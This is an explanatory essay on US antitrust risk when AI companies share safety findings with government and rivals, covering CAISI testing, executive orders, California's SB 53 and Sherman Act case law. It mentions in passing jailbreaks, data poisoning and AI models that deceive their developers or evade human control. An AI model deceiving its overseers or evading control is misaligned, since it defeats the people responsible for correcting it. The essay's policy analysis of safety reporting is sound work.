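# Antitrust risk when AI companies share safety information with government, and the case for an exemption

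## What AI companies tell governments, and what antitrust law forbids

Antitrust law protects competition between businesses. In the United States, it bars rival companies from fixing prices, dividing up customers or jointly limiting production, and it lets courts examine almost any other agreement between rivals for its effect on competition. The companies that build the most capable AI models are rivals, but they also learn things about their models that other people need to know for safety. For instance, a company may learn that its new model can find flaws in the software that runs a power grid, or that someone has found a way around the model's safeguards. Governments want to know about such problems early, as do other developers, whose own models may have the same problems.

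AI companies rarely create an antitrust problem just by giving safety information to a government. The risk grows when the information reaches competitors, or when competitors agree on how to respond to it. Since at least 2024, some developers and policy researchers have asked Congress or the antitrust agencies to reduce that risk through guidance or a statutory exemption. How large the risk is, and whether it justifies an exemption, depends on who shares what information with whom.

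### Dual-use capabilities and safety information

A dual-use capability is something an AI model can do that has legitimate uses but could also cause serious harm. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) used the order's wording because there was no standard definition, and worked through two imagined cases.

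In the biological case, a developer improves a design tool that can propose new viruses once someone has tuned it on pathogen data. With each version, more of the proposals would work. The tool could help vaccine researchers, but it could also help someone who wants a virus that spreads more easily. DNA-synthesis companies might miss that person's order because they screen mainly by comparing requested sequences with a database of known dangerous ones, and the tool can design proteins that do the same damage without resembling anything in the database. In the cyber case, a model partway through training can already find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure on its own. An attacker could use it to break in, but power grid operators could also use it to find and patch the vulnerabilities first.

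Many of the 66 experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained that existing definitions were too vague. This vagueness also matters legally, because if a company cannot tell whether a finding counts as a dual-use capability, it does not know whether a legal protection tied to that term would cover its report.

Test results are only part of what a frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability) knows about danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sorts the rest into weaknesses in the model, threats to it, and "capabilities of concern", which are roughly the dual-use capabilities above. Weaknesses include jailbreaks (prompts that get past the model's safeguards) and data poisoning (tampering with the material it learns from). Information about threats covers who is trying to steal or manipulate the model, and by what route.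 The developer also knows what countermeasures it has taken. All of this is safety information, but its commercial value varies a good deal. A rival may learn a lot about next quarter's products from detailed test results for an unreleased model, but would learn little about them from a list of jailbreaks.

### The channels in use

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit through which several large developers exchange safety information. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes information sharing as an ongoing, mostly voluntary exchange in which everyone both gives and receives. Incident reporting runs one way, from a company to an authority, after a defined event and usually under a legal duty. For antitrust purposes, the direction matters more than the duty, because a one-way report to an authority need not involve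 a competitor.

AI companies share safety information with the federal government mainly through testing before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, tests models under agreements with their developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026, and 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do, and evaluators from other agencies may take part, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National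 Security Testing*.

President Trump opened a second federal route on June 2, 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order told several departments to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. Agencies first build a classified benchmark of cyber skills, and the director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. It also set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in which the Treasury and the security agencies work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the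 search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Both arrangements can involve companies other than the one that supplied the information, but the order contains no antitrust provision.

State law adds a duty to report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of these models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Cal OES receives both the incident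 reports and the summaries through a confidential portal, described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Penalties reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review.

California's definition of an incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, theft of a model or loss of control over it that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. If a developer finds in testing that its model could help design a pathogen, that is not an incident, so the 15-day rule does not require a report. The finding may still appear in a quarterly summary, or in the risk summary that a large developer must publish when it releases the model. The state may pass reports to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security,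 and from 2027 it will publish anonymized annual summaries that any competitor can read.

The Frontier Model Forum is the only one of these channels in which competing developers routinely deal directly with each other, and it designed its legal arrangements with antitrust compliance in mind. As of May 2026, its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, which has an agreement with CAISI, was not a member. The members signed a sharing agreement in March 2025 and have since exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. In May 2026, the Forum was still exploring how it might share information with governments.

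### The 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure

Two years before the 2026 executive order, O'Brien and colleagues sketched a more complete system, Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a product privately tells the maker or a coordinating body, so that the flaw can be patched before attackers learn of it. O'Brien and colleagues wanted the same head start for everyone who has to defend against a dangerous AI capability.

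Their process would start with a "finder", which could be the developer's own test team, a contracted evaluator, an independent researcher or a government laboratory. The finder would report to a "coordinator", a clearinghouse preferably inside the government. The report would identify the model and describe the tests and their results, the countermeasures in place or planned, and the computing power used in training. It would omit the model's architecture, training data, and training and fine-tuning techniques, because a thief could use these to build a competing system. The coordinator would sort the reports and send each serious one to the lead agency for that kind of risk, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for biology. That agency would convene a working group of "defenders" to check the finding and act on it.

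In the cyber case, the developer reports its half-trained model to the coordinator, which alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency confirms the result and takes it to the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Over the following months, agencies and the developer use the model to find and repair flaws across several sectors. A year later, a hostile state builds a similarly strong model, uses it to attack American infrastructure and achieves almost nothing. This hopeful scenario assumes that the agencies can verify the finding quickly and that it stays secret. O'Brien and colleagues thought the coordinator could start with a staff of 15 and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports annually.

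The scheme also counts other AI companies as defenders, because they need to check whether their own models have the same capability. Sharing information among competitors raises antitrust questions, which the proposal addresses briefly. O'Brien and colleagues had found that developers were slow to share test results with each other, partly because they feared losing intellectual property and partly because it was unclear whether antitrust law allowed it. They suggested a "limited antitrust safe harbor" for companies sharing specified kinds of safety information with each other. As a precedent, they cited a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) assured companies that sharing cyber threat information would not normally raise antitrust concerns. They also acknowledged a weakness in the comparison, since information about a dual-use capability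 may be competitively sensitive by default, which is less often true of a malware warning.

For voluntary reports to the government, they proposed contracts instead, in which an agency would promise, among other things, to guard against disclosure to the reporting company's competitors. A shorter version for Congress, the Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, went a little further by listing antitrust among the liabilities a law might protect reporting companies from.

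Parts of the proposal now exist in altered form, but the reporting duty it was meant to build on is gone. Executive Order 14110 had required developers to report certain test results to the Commerce Department, but the Trump administration revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). CAISI does part of the coordinator's job. It is industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing, and it convenes a taskforce of experts from several agencies that somewhat resembles the proposed working groups. The clearinghouse in the 2026 order handles software flaws, so a finding about pathogen design has no obvious place in it. Early access is voluntary, whereas O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to make reporting compulsory. The antitrust safe harbor so far exists only in bills in Congress.

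### What the law forbids

The central statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and courts have long read this to mean only unreasonable restraints. A violation requires an agreement between two or more independent parties. The agreement need not be written, and a court can infer it from how the parties behaved. A developer that decides alone to hold back a model does not violate Section 1, even if its rivals then hold back theirs, each for its own reasons. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct by itself does not amount to a conspiracy.

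This is why a report to the government doesn't usually raise an antitrust problem. A developer's testing agreement with CAISI is a contract, but agreeing to have a model examined doesn't restrain trade between the developer and anyone else.

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair methods of competition", which include everything the Sherman Act prohibits and somewhat more. For example, the FTC has used it against companies that invited a rival to fix prices and were refused. Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not cover a refused invitation because it requires an agreement. Only the FTC can enforce section 5, so customers and competitors cannot sue under it.

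Once there is an agreement, the outcome depends heavily on which test a court applies. Under the per se rule, some agreements between competitors are illegal whatever the parties' motives and without any proof of the agreements' effects. The standard example is price-fixing, but the rule normally also covers agreements to divide markets or restrict output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, imagines two developers that agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price so that both can keep funding safety research. A court could well condemn that as ordinary price-fixing.

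Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, in which the court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Under the steps the Supreme Court set out in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the plaintiff must first prove substantial harm to competition in some market. The defendants must then justify the agreement by a benefit to competition, such as a better product. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that they could have achieved the same benefit with less restraint on competition. Felstead thinks most safety collaboration would probably survive this test, including joint testing and the sharing of incident reports. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models.

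Courts, however, count only benefits to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a reason to suppress competition. An AI developer can argue that sharing test results benefits competition by leading to better and more trustworthy products, but it cannot count on a court to accept that the technology's dangers justify less competition.

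### Who can sue, and for how much

The Justice Department can bring civil cases and is the only federal body that can prosecute crimes under the Sherman Act. It usually reserves criminal prosecution for clear cartels. A convicted company faces fines of up to $100 million, sometimes more, and a convicted individual faces up to ten years in prison. The FTC brings civil cases. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, and most states have antitrust laws of their own. Private parties can sue as well, and they bring most of the cases. This makes legal certainty harder to get, because no official controls what a private plaintiff does.

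Under section 4 of the Clayton Act of 1914, a private plaintiff who wins recovers three times the loss, plus attorney's fees. The loss must result from harm to competition, so a customer who paid too much can recover, but a rival that merely lost business to a better product cannot. Liability is also joint, so each member of an unlawful agreement is liable for all of the damage, including damage from the other members' sales.

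An example with invented numbers shows how these rules combine. Developers A, B and C make an agreement that a court later finds unlawful, and their customers overpay by $40 million in all: $20 million to A, $15 million to B and $5 million to C. Tripling brings the award to $120 million. A settles early for $20 million and B for $10 million. Courts subtract settlements after tripling, so if C goes to trial and loses, it owes

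3 × $40 million − $30 million = $90 million,

which is eighteen times the overcharge on its own sales, and it pays the customers' lawyers too. C cannot make A and B share the bill, because the Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that federal antitrust law gives defendants no such right. If a statute limited the customers to their actual loss, C would owe $40 million − $30 million = $10 million. The smallest participant therefore has the most to fear from holding out, and a strong reason to settle even a case it might win.

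These damages are all calculated from an overcharge, so if there is no overcharge, the damages are zero. A warning from one developer to another about a jailbreak seems unlikely to raise anyone's price. The developers would still have to pay to defend a suit. *Twombly* lets judges dismiss early any complaint that alleges too few facts, partly because exchanging evidence in antitrust cases is so expensive. But a complaint that cites a signed agreement between the leading developers already has evidence of an agreement, which the complaint in *Twombly* lacked. It would still have to allege harm to competition. Felstead argues that developers may find that the legal, financial and reputational burden of a case outweighs the benefit of working together, even if they expect to win.

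### Four kinds of protection

Lawmakers and agencies can lower this exposure in several ways, which differ mainly in who can still go to court. Felstead surveys the precedents below, among others.

| Form | What it does | Who can still sue | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | A statute takes defined conduct outside the antitrust laws | Nobody under the laws it covers, if the conduct fits the definition | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015), for cyber threat information |
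| Safe harbor | A statute or an agency sets conditions under which conduct is safe | Depends on the author: an agency's safe harbor does not bind states or private parties | "Safety zones" in the 2000 federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors, withdrawn in December 2024 |
| Agency guidance | The Justice Department or the FTC explains how it would judge the conduct | States, private parties, and the agency itself if its policy changes | The 2014 statement on cyber threat information |
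| Reduction of damages | A statute limits recovery to the actual loss | Everyone, but for less money | National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, for joint ventures that notify the government |

People in the AI debate often use these terms loosely. O'Brien and colleagues asked for a safe harbor and cited the 2014 statement as an analogy, but that statement is guidance and does not protect anyone from a private suit. The memo from the Federation of American Scientists listed two ways to create a safe harbor for an independent clearinghouse that passes safety information between AI companies: legislation similar to CISA 2015, or a no-action letter from the FTC. Such a statute would defeat a customer's claim for triple damages if the exchange met its terms. With a no-action letter, the FTC would tell the companies only that it does not plan to act, and the Justice Department,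 state attorneys general and customers could still sue.

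## Where the risk arises between company, government and competitors

In a hypothetical case, three frontier developers, A, B and C, each have a new model close to release. In testing, A finds that its model gives real help with a dangerous pathogen, because it can spot and correct mistakes in a beginner's laboratory plan. A tells CAISI, which asks B and C whether their models do the same. B and C test their models and answer. Researchers from the three companies then compare results, and the companies discuss holding all three models back for 60 days while they improve their safeguards.

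The antitrust risk changes several times between A's first report and the 60-day hold, even though nobody in this scenario is trying to raise a price. This is because liability under Section 1 of the Sherman Act depends on whether competitors have agreed with each other and on how their agreement affects competition. The table takes the events one at a time and adds two that could easily happen along the way, a report that the companies draft together and a meeting that CAISI convenes.

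| Event | Is there an agreement between competitors? | What a plaintiff would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| A reports to CAISI | No | An agreement with a competitor, which the report does not supply |
| A, B and C report separately | No, unless they settled beforehand what to report | A hidden agreement behind the similar reports, and harm to competition |
| A, B and C draft one report | Yes, to approach the government together | That the approach was a sham, or that the companies also made a harmful agreement outside it |
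| CAISI passes A's findings to B and C | Not from that alone | That the companies used CAISI as a channel for an exchange or a deal among themselves, and harm to competition |
| CAISI convenes a meeting | Not from attendance alone | That the companies reached an understanding there, and harm to competition |
| Researchers exchange results directly | Usually yes, to exchange information | That the exchange harmed competition in some market |
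| The companies agree on a 60-day hold | Yes | Only the agreement, if the court applies the per se rule; otherwise harm to competition as well |

### Separate reports

A's first report involves no competitor. The answers from B and C look a little more like joint action, since three competitors are telling one agency similar things in the same month. But CAISI asked them all the same question, which explains the timing. A plaintiff would need evidence that pointed to an agreement rather than separate decisions, such as messages in which B and C agreed on what to say. Courts require such evidence. In 2024, the federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of a suit against dealers in US government debt. The plaintiffs alleged that the dealers had shared confidential information and rigged more than 2,000 Treasury auctions over eight years, but they failed to demonstrate an agreement,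 according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Second Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Conspiracy Claims*.

Companies can lose this protection by agreeing on the terms of their reports. Suppose A, B and C would each give the government 90 days' early access, rather than the 30 in Executive Order 14409, but each fears losing customers if it waits alone. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* uses a similar example and argues that antitrust fears would probably stop the companies from coordinating. (Its authors have a stake in this argument because they developed an earlier legislative proposal and advised the sponsors of a 2026 bill.) An agreement to wait together would benefit the government, but the companies would be making promises to each other that keep three products off the market for longer.

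### Joint reports and the right to petition

If the three companies write a single report to CAISI, they have agreed on something. But competitors are free to approach the government together under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases. Courts rather than Congress created this protection, as they did most antitrust exemptions, according to WilmerHale's *Antitrust Exemptions and Immunities* (2001).

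In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had paid for a publicity campaign to turn the public and lawmakers against long-distance trucking, which competed with them for freight. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not stop competitors from jointly lobbying a legislature or the executive, even if they hope to damage a rival. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the rule to large coal companies and a union that had lobbied the Secretary of Labor for a higher minimum wage, allegedly to drive smaller mines out of business. A, B and C can therefore ask CAISI together to warn other agencies about the pathogen problem. They can also ask Congress to make every developer wait 60 days. If Congress did so, the companies would be obeying a law and need no agreement with each other.

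The doctrine protects the request, but not everything the companies do while making it. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C. had refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. The city passed the legislation they wanted, but the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal per se because the lawyers had restrained trade themselves to obtain the law. Three developers that jointly withheld their models until Congress passed a safety bill would face the same objection.

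To be protected, petitioning must also be directed at a government. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a private association's annual meeting with new members, who voted against approving a rival plastic product for its electrical code. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as petitioning, even though many states and cities adopted the code as law. The Frontier Model Forum is also a private body, so its members' agreements there would not gain protection just because governments later adopted them.

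There is also an exception for shams, where a company uses the government's process to harm a competitor and doesn't care about the result. A truthful report about a pathogen is unlikely to count as a sham. It is less clear whether a report that asks for nothing counts as a petition. In 2006, FTC staff argued that the doctrine should not cover routine filings outside the political arena that call only for a mechanical response. A joint report that asks CAISI to do something, such as repeat the tests or alert DNA-synthesis companies, has a better claim to protection than a table of results alone.

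Drafting creates a further problem, because B may read A's results while the companies work on the text. Courts have extended the protection to some conduct incidental to a petition, but a plaintiff could argue that CAISI didn't need B to see A's figures. The companies can largely avoid the argument by writing a common request and sending their test results to CAISI in separate annexes.

### When the government passes information on

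B and C will learn something from CAISI's question however it is worded. If CAISI asks whether their models can correct errors in work on a particular pathogen, they will guess that another developer's model can. Because there are so few frontier developers, they may also guess whose model it is. CAISI would reveal much more if it attached A's test results and the model's name.

CAISI's choice to do this does not by itself mean that competitors have an agreement with each other. A plaintiff could still try to prove a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a central party (the hub) instead of dealing with each other. The hub's separate dealings with each competitor are the spokes. The plaintiff must also prove an understanding among the competitors themselves, called the rim, because without it there are only separate arrangements with the same party.

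Courts can infer the rim, meaning the agreement among competitors, from circumstantial evidence. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients, demanding that they stop cheaper cinemas from showing their best films below a minimum ticket price. Each distributor knew that the others had received the demand, and each stood to lose business if it complied alone. They made the changes in several cities, and the Supreme Court allowed the trial court to infer an agreement among them. The evidence was stronger in *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000). The retailer wanted toy makers to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs, and several agreed on condition that their competitors did the same. Toys "R" Us passed these assurances from one manufacturer to another.

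CAISI could end up in the retailer's position without meaning to. Suppose an official asks B to delay its model, B says it will if A and C do too, and the official passes this on to A and C. If all three then delay, a plaintiff has good evidence of a rim. If the official instead asks each company to decide for itself and doesn't report the others' answers, the plaintiff can show only parallel conduct.

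Competitors can also exchange information through a hub. If A reports to CAISI on the understanding that CAISI will pass A's results to B and C and send theirs back, CAISI acts as a trade association or consultant does in other industries. A's report looks much less like part of an exchange if CAISI made no such promise and later decided on its own to warn the others.

The chapter *Standard Setting by Governmental or Quasi-Governmental Bodies* explains that federal agencies, and officials acting in their official capacity, are immune from antitrust liability. CAISI itself therefore faces little risk. The companies don't share that immunity, so a plaintiff could sue A, B and C over an arrangement that CAISI designed.

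### Why official encouragement is not enough

Suppose CAISI now invites the three companies to a meeting. Attending is lawful, and an official chairing it can stop a discussion that drifts toward prices or product plans. But the official's invitation does not make any agreement the companies reach there lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld convictions for conduct that had grown out of a federal program.

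In the early 1930s, small refiners were dumping surplus gasoline at very low prices. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, the Interior Secretary administered a code for the oil industry, and officials worked with the companies to stabilize the market. In 1935 and 1936, the major companies ran programs in which each bought surplus gasoline from chosen small refiners. Federal prosecutors charged them with fixing prices after the Supreme Court had struck down the central part of the 1933 act in another case. At trial, the companies offered to prove that a government board had encouraged the larger ones to buy up surplus crude oil in 1933. One witness testified that the board could not tell him how to deal with the price wars but would authorize him to deal with their causes.

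The 1940 decision restored the convictions of 12 companies and five executives. The majority said that even if federal employees had known of the buying programs and tacitly approved them, the companies had no immunity, because they had not followed the specific procedure Congress had set for obtaining it. The fines were small, at $5,000 for each company and $1,000 for each executive. According to the dissent, the prosecutor had suggested to the jury that the Interior Secretary, whose department had administered the industry's code a few years earlier, wanted the case brought.

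CAISI has no authority over antitrust cases. If one of its officials urges A, B and C to exchange information, the Justice Department, a state attorney general or a customer can still sue them. CAISI also cannot write antitrust immunity into its testing agreements, because the Supreme Court held in *Otter Tail Power v. United States* (1973) that government contracting officers cannot grant it. Congress currently offers official routes to protection, including voluntary agreements under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. Companies that rely on an official's encouragement instead are in much the same position as the oil companies were.

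Government encouragement may still help the companies in practice. The Justice Department would probably hesitate to prosecute people for doing what another department had asked, and a criminal conviction generally requires proof of intent. Private plaintiffs seeking damages don't have these reasons to hold back.

### When regulation displaces antitrust law

A federal regulatory system can displace antitrust law even if Congress never said so, but this is rare. In the OECD's *The Regulated Conduct Defence* (2011), the United States said that American law has no general defense for regulated conduct. Courts try to apply both laws, and they set antitrust law aside only as far as necessary to make the regulatory statute work.

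The Supreme Court found antitrust immunity necessary in *Credit Suisse Securities v. Billing* (2007). Investors claimed that banks had conspired to make buyers of newly issued shares pay more than they should, partly by requiring them to buy further shares later at higher prices. The Court considered whether the conduct was at the heart of securities regulation, whether the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had the power to regulate it, whether the SEC was actively using that power, and whether antitrust suits would seriously conflict with the SEC's work. All four factors favored immunity. Banks have to cooperate to sell a new issue, and the SEC draws fine lines between the cooperation it permits and what it forbids. Juries across the country might have drawn those lines differently. The Court ruled for the banks even assuming that the SEC disapproved of what they had done.

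The companies in the pathogen case would struggle on every point. No federal statute regulates how frontier developers share test results or time their releases. CAISI can't order a company to do anything, and Executive Order 14409 did not change that. Antitrust law also doesn't conflict with CAISI testing, because a company can let CAISI test its model without agreeing on anything with a rival. The doctrine depends on what Congress intended in a statute, so an executive order would be weak support for applying it.

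A company that holds back a model to comply with a binding government order has not agreed on anything with a competitor. In 2026, for example, the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models for 18 days, according to Just Security.

State law can separately shield companies from antitrust liability through state-action immunity. Private companies qualify only if the state has clearly expressed a policy of restricting competition in the relevant way and actively supervises what they do. California's SB 53 does not call for developers to exchange results or delay models together, so it wouldn't protect A, B and C if they did.

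### Direct exchange between researchers

Suppose a biosecurity researcher at A sends the company's test results to a counterpart at B, who replies with B's. A court needs very little to find an agreement here, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969) shows. Eighteen companies shipped about 90 percent of the cardboard boxes produced in the southeastern United States. When one asked another for the latest price it had charged or quoted to a particular customer, the other usually gave it. None promised to charge any particular price. The requests were irregular, the companies were free to stop, and they could often have found the price elsewhere. The Court still found an agreement, because a company that asked for a price was showing that it would give one in return.

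Carstensen (2020), an emeritus law professor at the University of Wisconsin, makes the general point that an exchange requires an understanding to exchange, which already supplies the agreement that Section 1 requires. A one-way warning is easier to defend because, if neither company expects anything in return, a plaintiff will find it hard to say what they agreed on.

The harder question is whether the exchange harmed competition, and in the box case the Court thought it had. There were few large sellers, their boxes were practically identical, and customers bought only what they needed at the time. A company that learned a competitor's price usually matched it, so the exchange held prices steady. The three dissenting justices pointed out that prices had been falling, that a newcomer could start up for $50,000 to $75,000, and that the number of manufacturers had risen from 30 to 51 in eight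 years. Justice Fortas voted with the majority but wanted proof of an actual effect. He found it partly in evidence that price cuts had sometimes become exceptionally sharp when companies stopped exchanging prices.

The opinion left it unclear whether exchanging prices was illegal per se. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. United States Gypsum Co* (1978) confirmed that it is not. Plasterboard makers had phoned each other to check what they were offering particular customers. They said they needed to make these calls to comply with another federal law, which lets a seller offer one customer a lower price to match a competitor's offer. The Court rejected this defense because a seller could satisfy that law without calling its competitor. But it also said that exchanges of information can make markets more competitive, and that courts should look above all at the structure of the industry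 and the nature of the information. A developer that swaps data with a rival to meet a safety requirement should expect to be asked whether it could have complied without the rival's data.

Sonia Sotomayor (2001) applied these factors in detail as an appeals court judge in *Todd v. Exxon Corp*. An employee accused 14 oil companies, which employed 80 to 90 percent of the industry's workforce, of using salary surveys to keep pay down. The consulting firm Towers Perrin collected the data and sent it back to the companies, but employees never saw it. Participants could ask for figures drawn from as few as three competitors, and their staff met at least three times a year to discuss current and future salary budgets. Exxon allegedly cut its pay by 4.1 percent relative to six major competitors between 1987 and 1994.

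The companies argued that jobs at different firms varied too much for coordination. Sotomayor answered that the companies had solved this problem themselves by matching their jobs to 155 benchmark positions at Chevron and adjusting for the differences. She explained that exchanging current or future data is more suspicious than exchanging old data, and that figures for individual companies are more suspicious than averages. She also counted publication of the data in favor of an exchange and frequent meetings against it. She ruled only that the complaint was good enough for the case to proceed, under a more lenient standard than courts have used since *Twombly*.

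Using a consultant did not protect the oil companies' surveys from antitrust challenge, but an intermediary can still reduce the risk. The United States' note for the OECD's *Roundtable on Information Exchanges Between Competitors Under Competition Law* (2010) describes direct exchange as more likely to harm competition than exchange through an intermediary. Other factors it lists are the companies' intent, the frequency of the exchange and any safeguards that limit who sees sensitive material. More recently, the Justice Department took a strict view in a case about pork prices, telling the court that agreements to exchange competitively sensitive information can break the law in themselves. It also urged the court to focus on the exchange's justification and market context rather than on market shares, according to commentary in The Sling.

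Industry structure counts against A, B and C. There are few frontier developers, and training a competitive model costs far more than opening a box factory did in the 1960s. Their products differ more than boxes do, but a shared safety test would make the products easier to compare, much as the benchmark jobs made salaries easier to compare.

The nature of the information helps them more. The Supreme Court's leading cases concerned prices, output and sales, and *Todd* concerned pay. A plaintiff suing over pathogen tests would have to explain how sharing the results weakened competition. It might argue that B learned from them that A's model was no better than its own, and so felt safe spending less on improvements or charging more. But the results could equally have shown B that it was behind and made it work harder. The plaintiff would have to prove which happened, or at least which was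 likely.

Some of the features that normally reassure courts about information exchanges would defeat the purpose of a safety warning. In *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court approved an exchange among flooring companies partly because their figures were averages from past sales and customers could read them. A pathogen warning has to be recent and specific, and publishing it could help the people it is meant to stop. The agencies' old safety zone for health-care price surveys was also a poor fit for such warnings. It required an outside manager, data more than three months old and at least five participants, none of which supplied more than a quarter of the data. With only three companies, A, B and C would not have qualified even before the agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023.

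*Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925) is a more useful precedent. Cement companies promised builders a fixed price for the cement needed on a particular job. When prices rose, some builders claimed to need more than they did and kept the cheap surplus. The manufacturers exchanged contract details to catch these builders, and the Supreme Court allowed it because the exchange protected the manufacturers from fraud. AI developers that share details of accounts caught stealing model outputs could make much the same argument. The decision would help less with A's pathogen results, because these describe A's own product and not a dishonest customer.

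### From exchanging results to agreeing on a hold

Once A, B and C agree to keep their products off the market for 60 days, the plaintiff no longer needs to base its case on their exchange of information. It will argue that the agreement itself limits output and is illegal per se. CAISI's presence when the companies reached the agreement makes no difference.

The companies might instead compare results and each decide alone to wait 60 days. That would be lawful, but they could find it hard to prove that they decided independently. As Sotomayor explains, an exchange of information can be illegal in itself or can serve as evidence of some other agreement. Three companies that discussed a 60-day hold and then all waited 60 days would give a plaintiff much of its evidence, even if the exchange of test results was harmless. Each company's best defense would be records of its own reasons for waiting,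 made before it knew what the others would do.

### Which safety information is most sensitive

No court has ranked AI safety information by sensitivity, but the general criteria suggest an order. The 2010 OECD note identifies prices, output, major costs, marketing strategies and new product development as the subjects most likely to cause antitrust problems. Felstead applies the same reasoning to AI and gives projected release dates and pricing plans as examples of commercially sensitive information. The table lists information from least to most sensitive.

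| Information | What a competitor learns about the sender's business | How to reveal less |
|---|---|---|
| Attack indicators, such as suspicious accounts and network addresses | Almost nothing, unless the accounts belong to genuine customers | Share only accounts with evidence of abuse |
| Jailbreaks and other weaknesses | Little | Describe the attack and leave out the design of the defenses |
| Test methods | Which abilities the sender cares about | Use published or jointly developed tests |
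| Test results for released models | Little, since a competitor can often run the test itself | Share the dangerous result and leave out the rest |
| Test results for unreleased models | What the next product can do | Say only whether the model crossed a set threshold |
| General capability levels | How the next product compares with the competitor's own | Leave out; a specific warning rarely needs them |
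| Compute plans | How large a model the sender could train, and how much service it could sell | Give past totals or broad ranges, and only to the government |
| Costs and prices | How far the sender could cut its prices | Leave out |
| Release dates | When the competitor will face a new product, and how long it can wait | Give only to the government |

The sharing in the first row is the easiest to defend. Just Security reports that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has listed information that American companies could usefully share to counter distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). The list includes account details, the networks accounts connect from, behavior patterns, and hashed prompts, which let companies recognize a repeated prompt without passing on its text. All of this describes the attacker, but an account could turn out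 to belong to an ordinary customer. The main commercial risk is that a competitor would then learn which supplier that customer uses and how much.

Unreleased models are much more sensitive than released ones. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 tests to public models because they feared that work on unreleased ones would attract regulators. A competitor with access to an unreleased model might also infer things it had not been told, such as how close the model was to launch.

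Compute is a difficult case because it is commercially sensitive but safety reports may include it, as in the 2024 proposal by O'Brien and colleagues. A past figure for one model is less sensitive than a plan for the next. But if the government's coordinator passed A's whole report to other developers, they would learn something about A's costs that they didn't need for checking their own models.

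The order also shows how A could word its warning. To repeat the test, B needs to know which kind of task to test and which prompts brought out the dangerous ability. A can leave out its overall scores, the size of the model and the launch date, because B doesn't need them.

That stops working once the companies turn to the 60-day hold, because they can't settle when it should begin, or whether it burdens them equally, without discussing their release dates.

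## When companies agree to delay or limit a model

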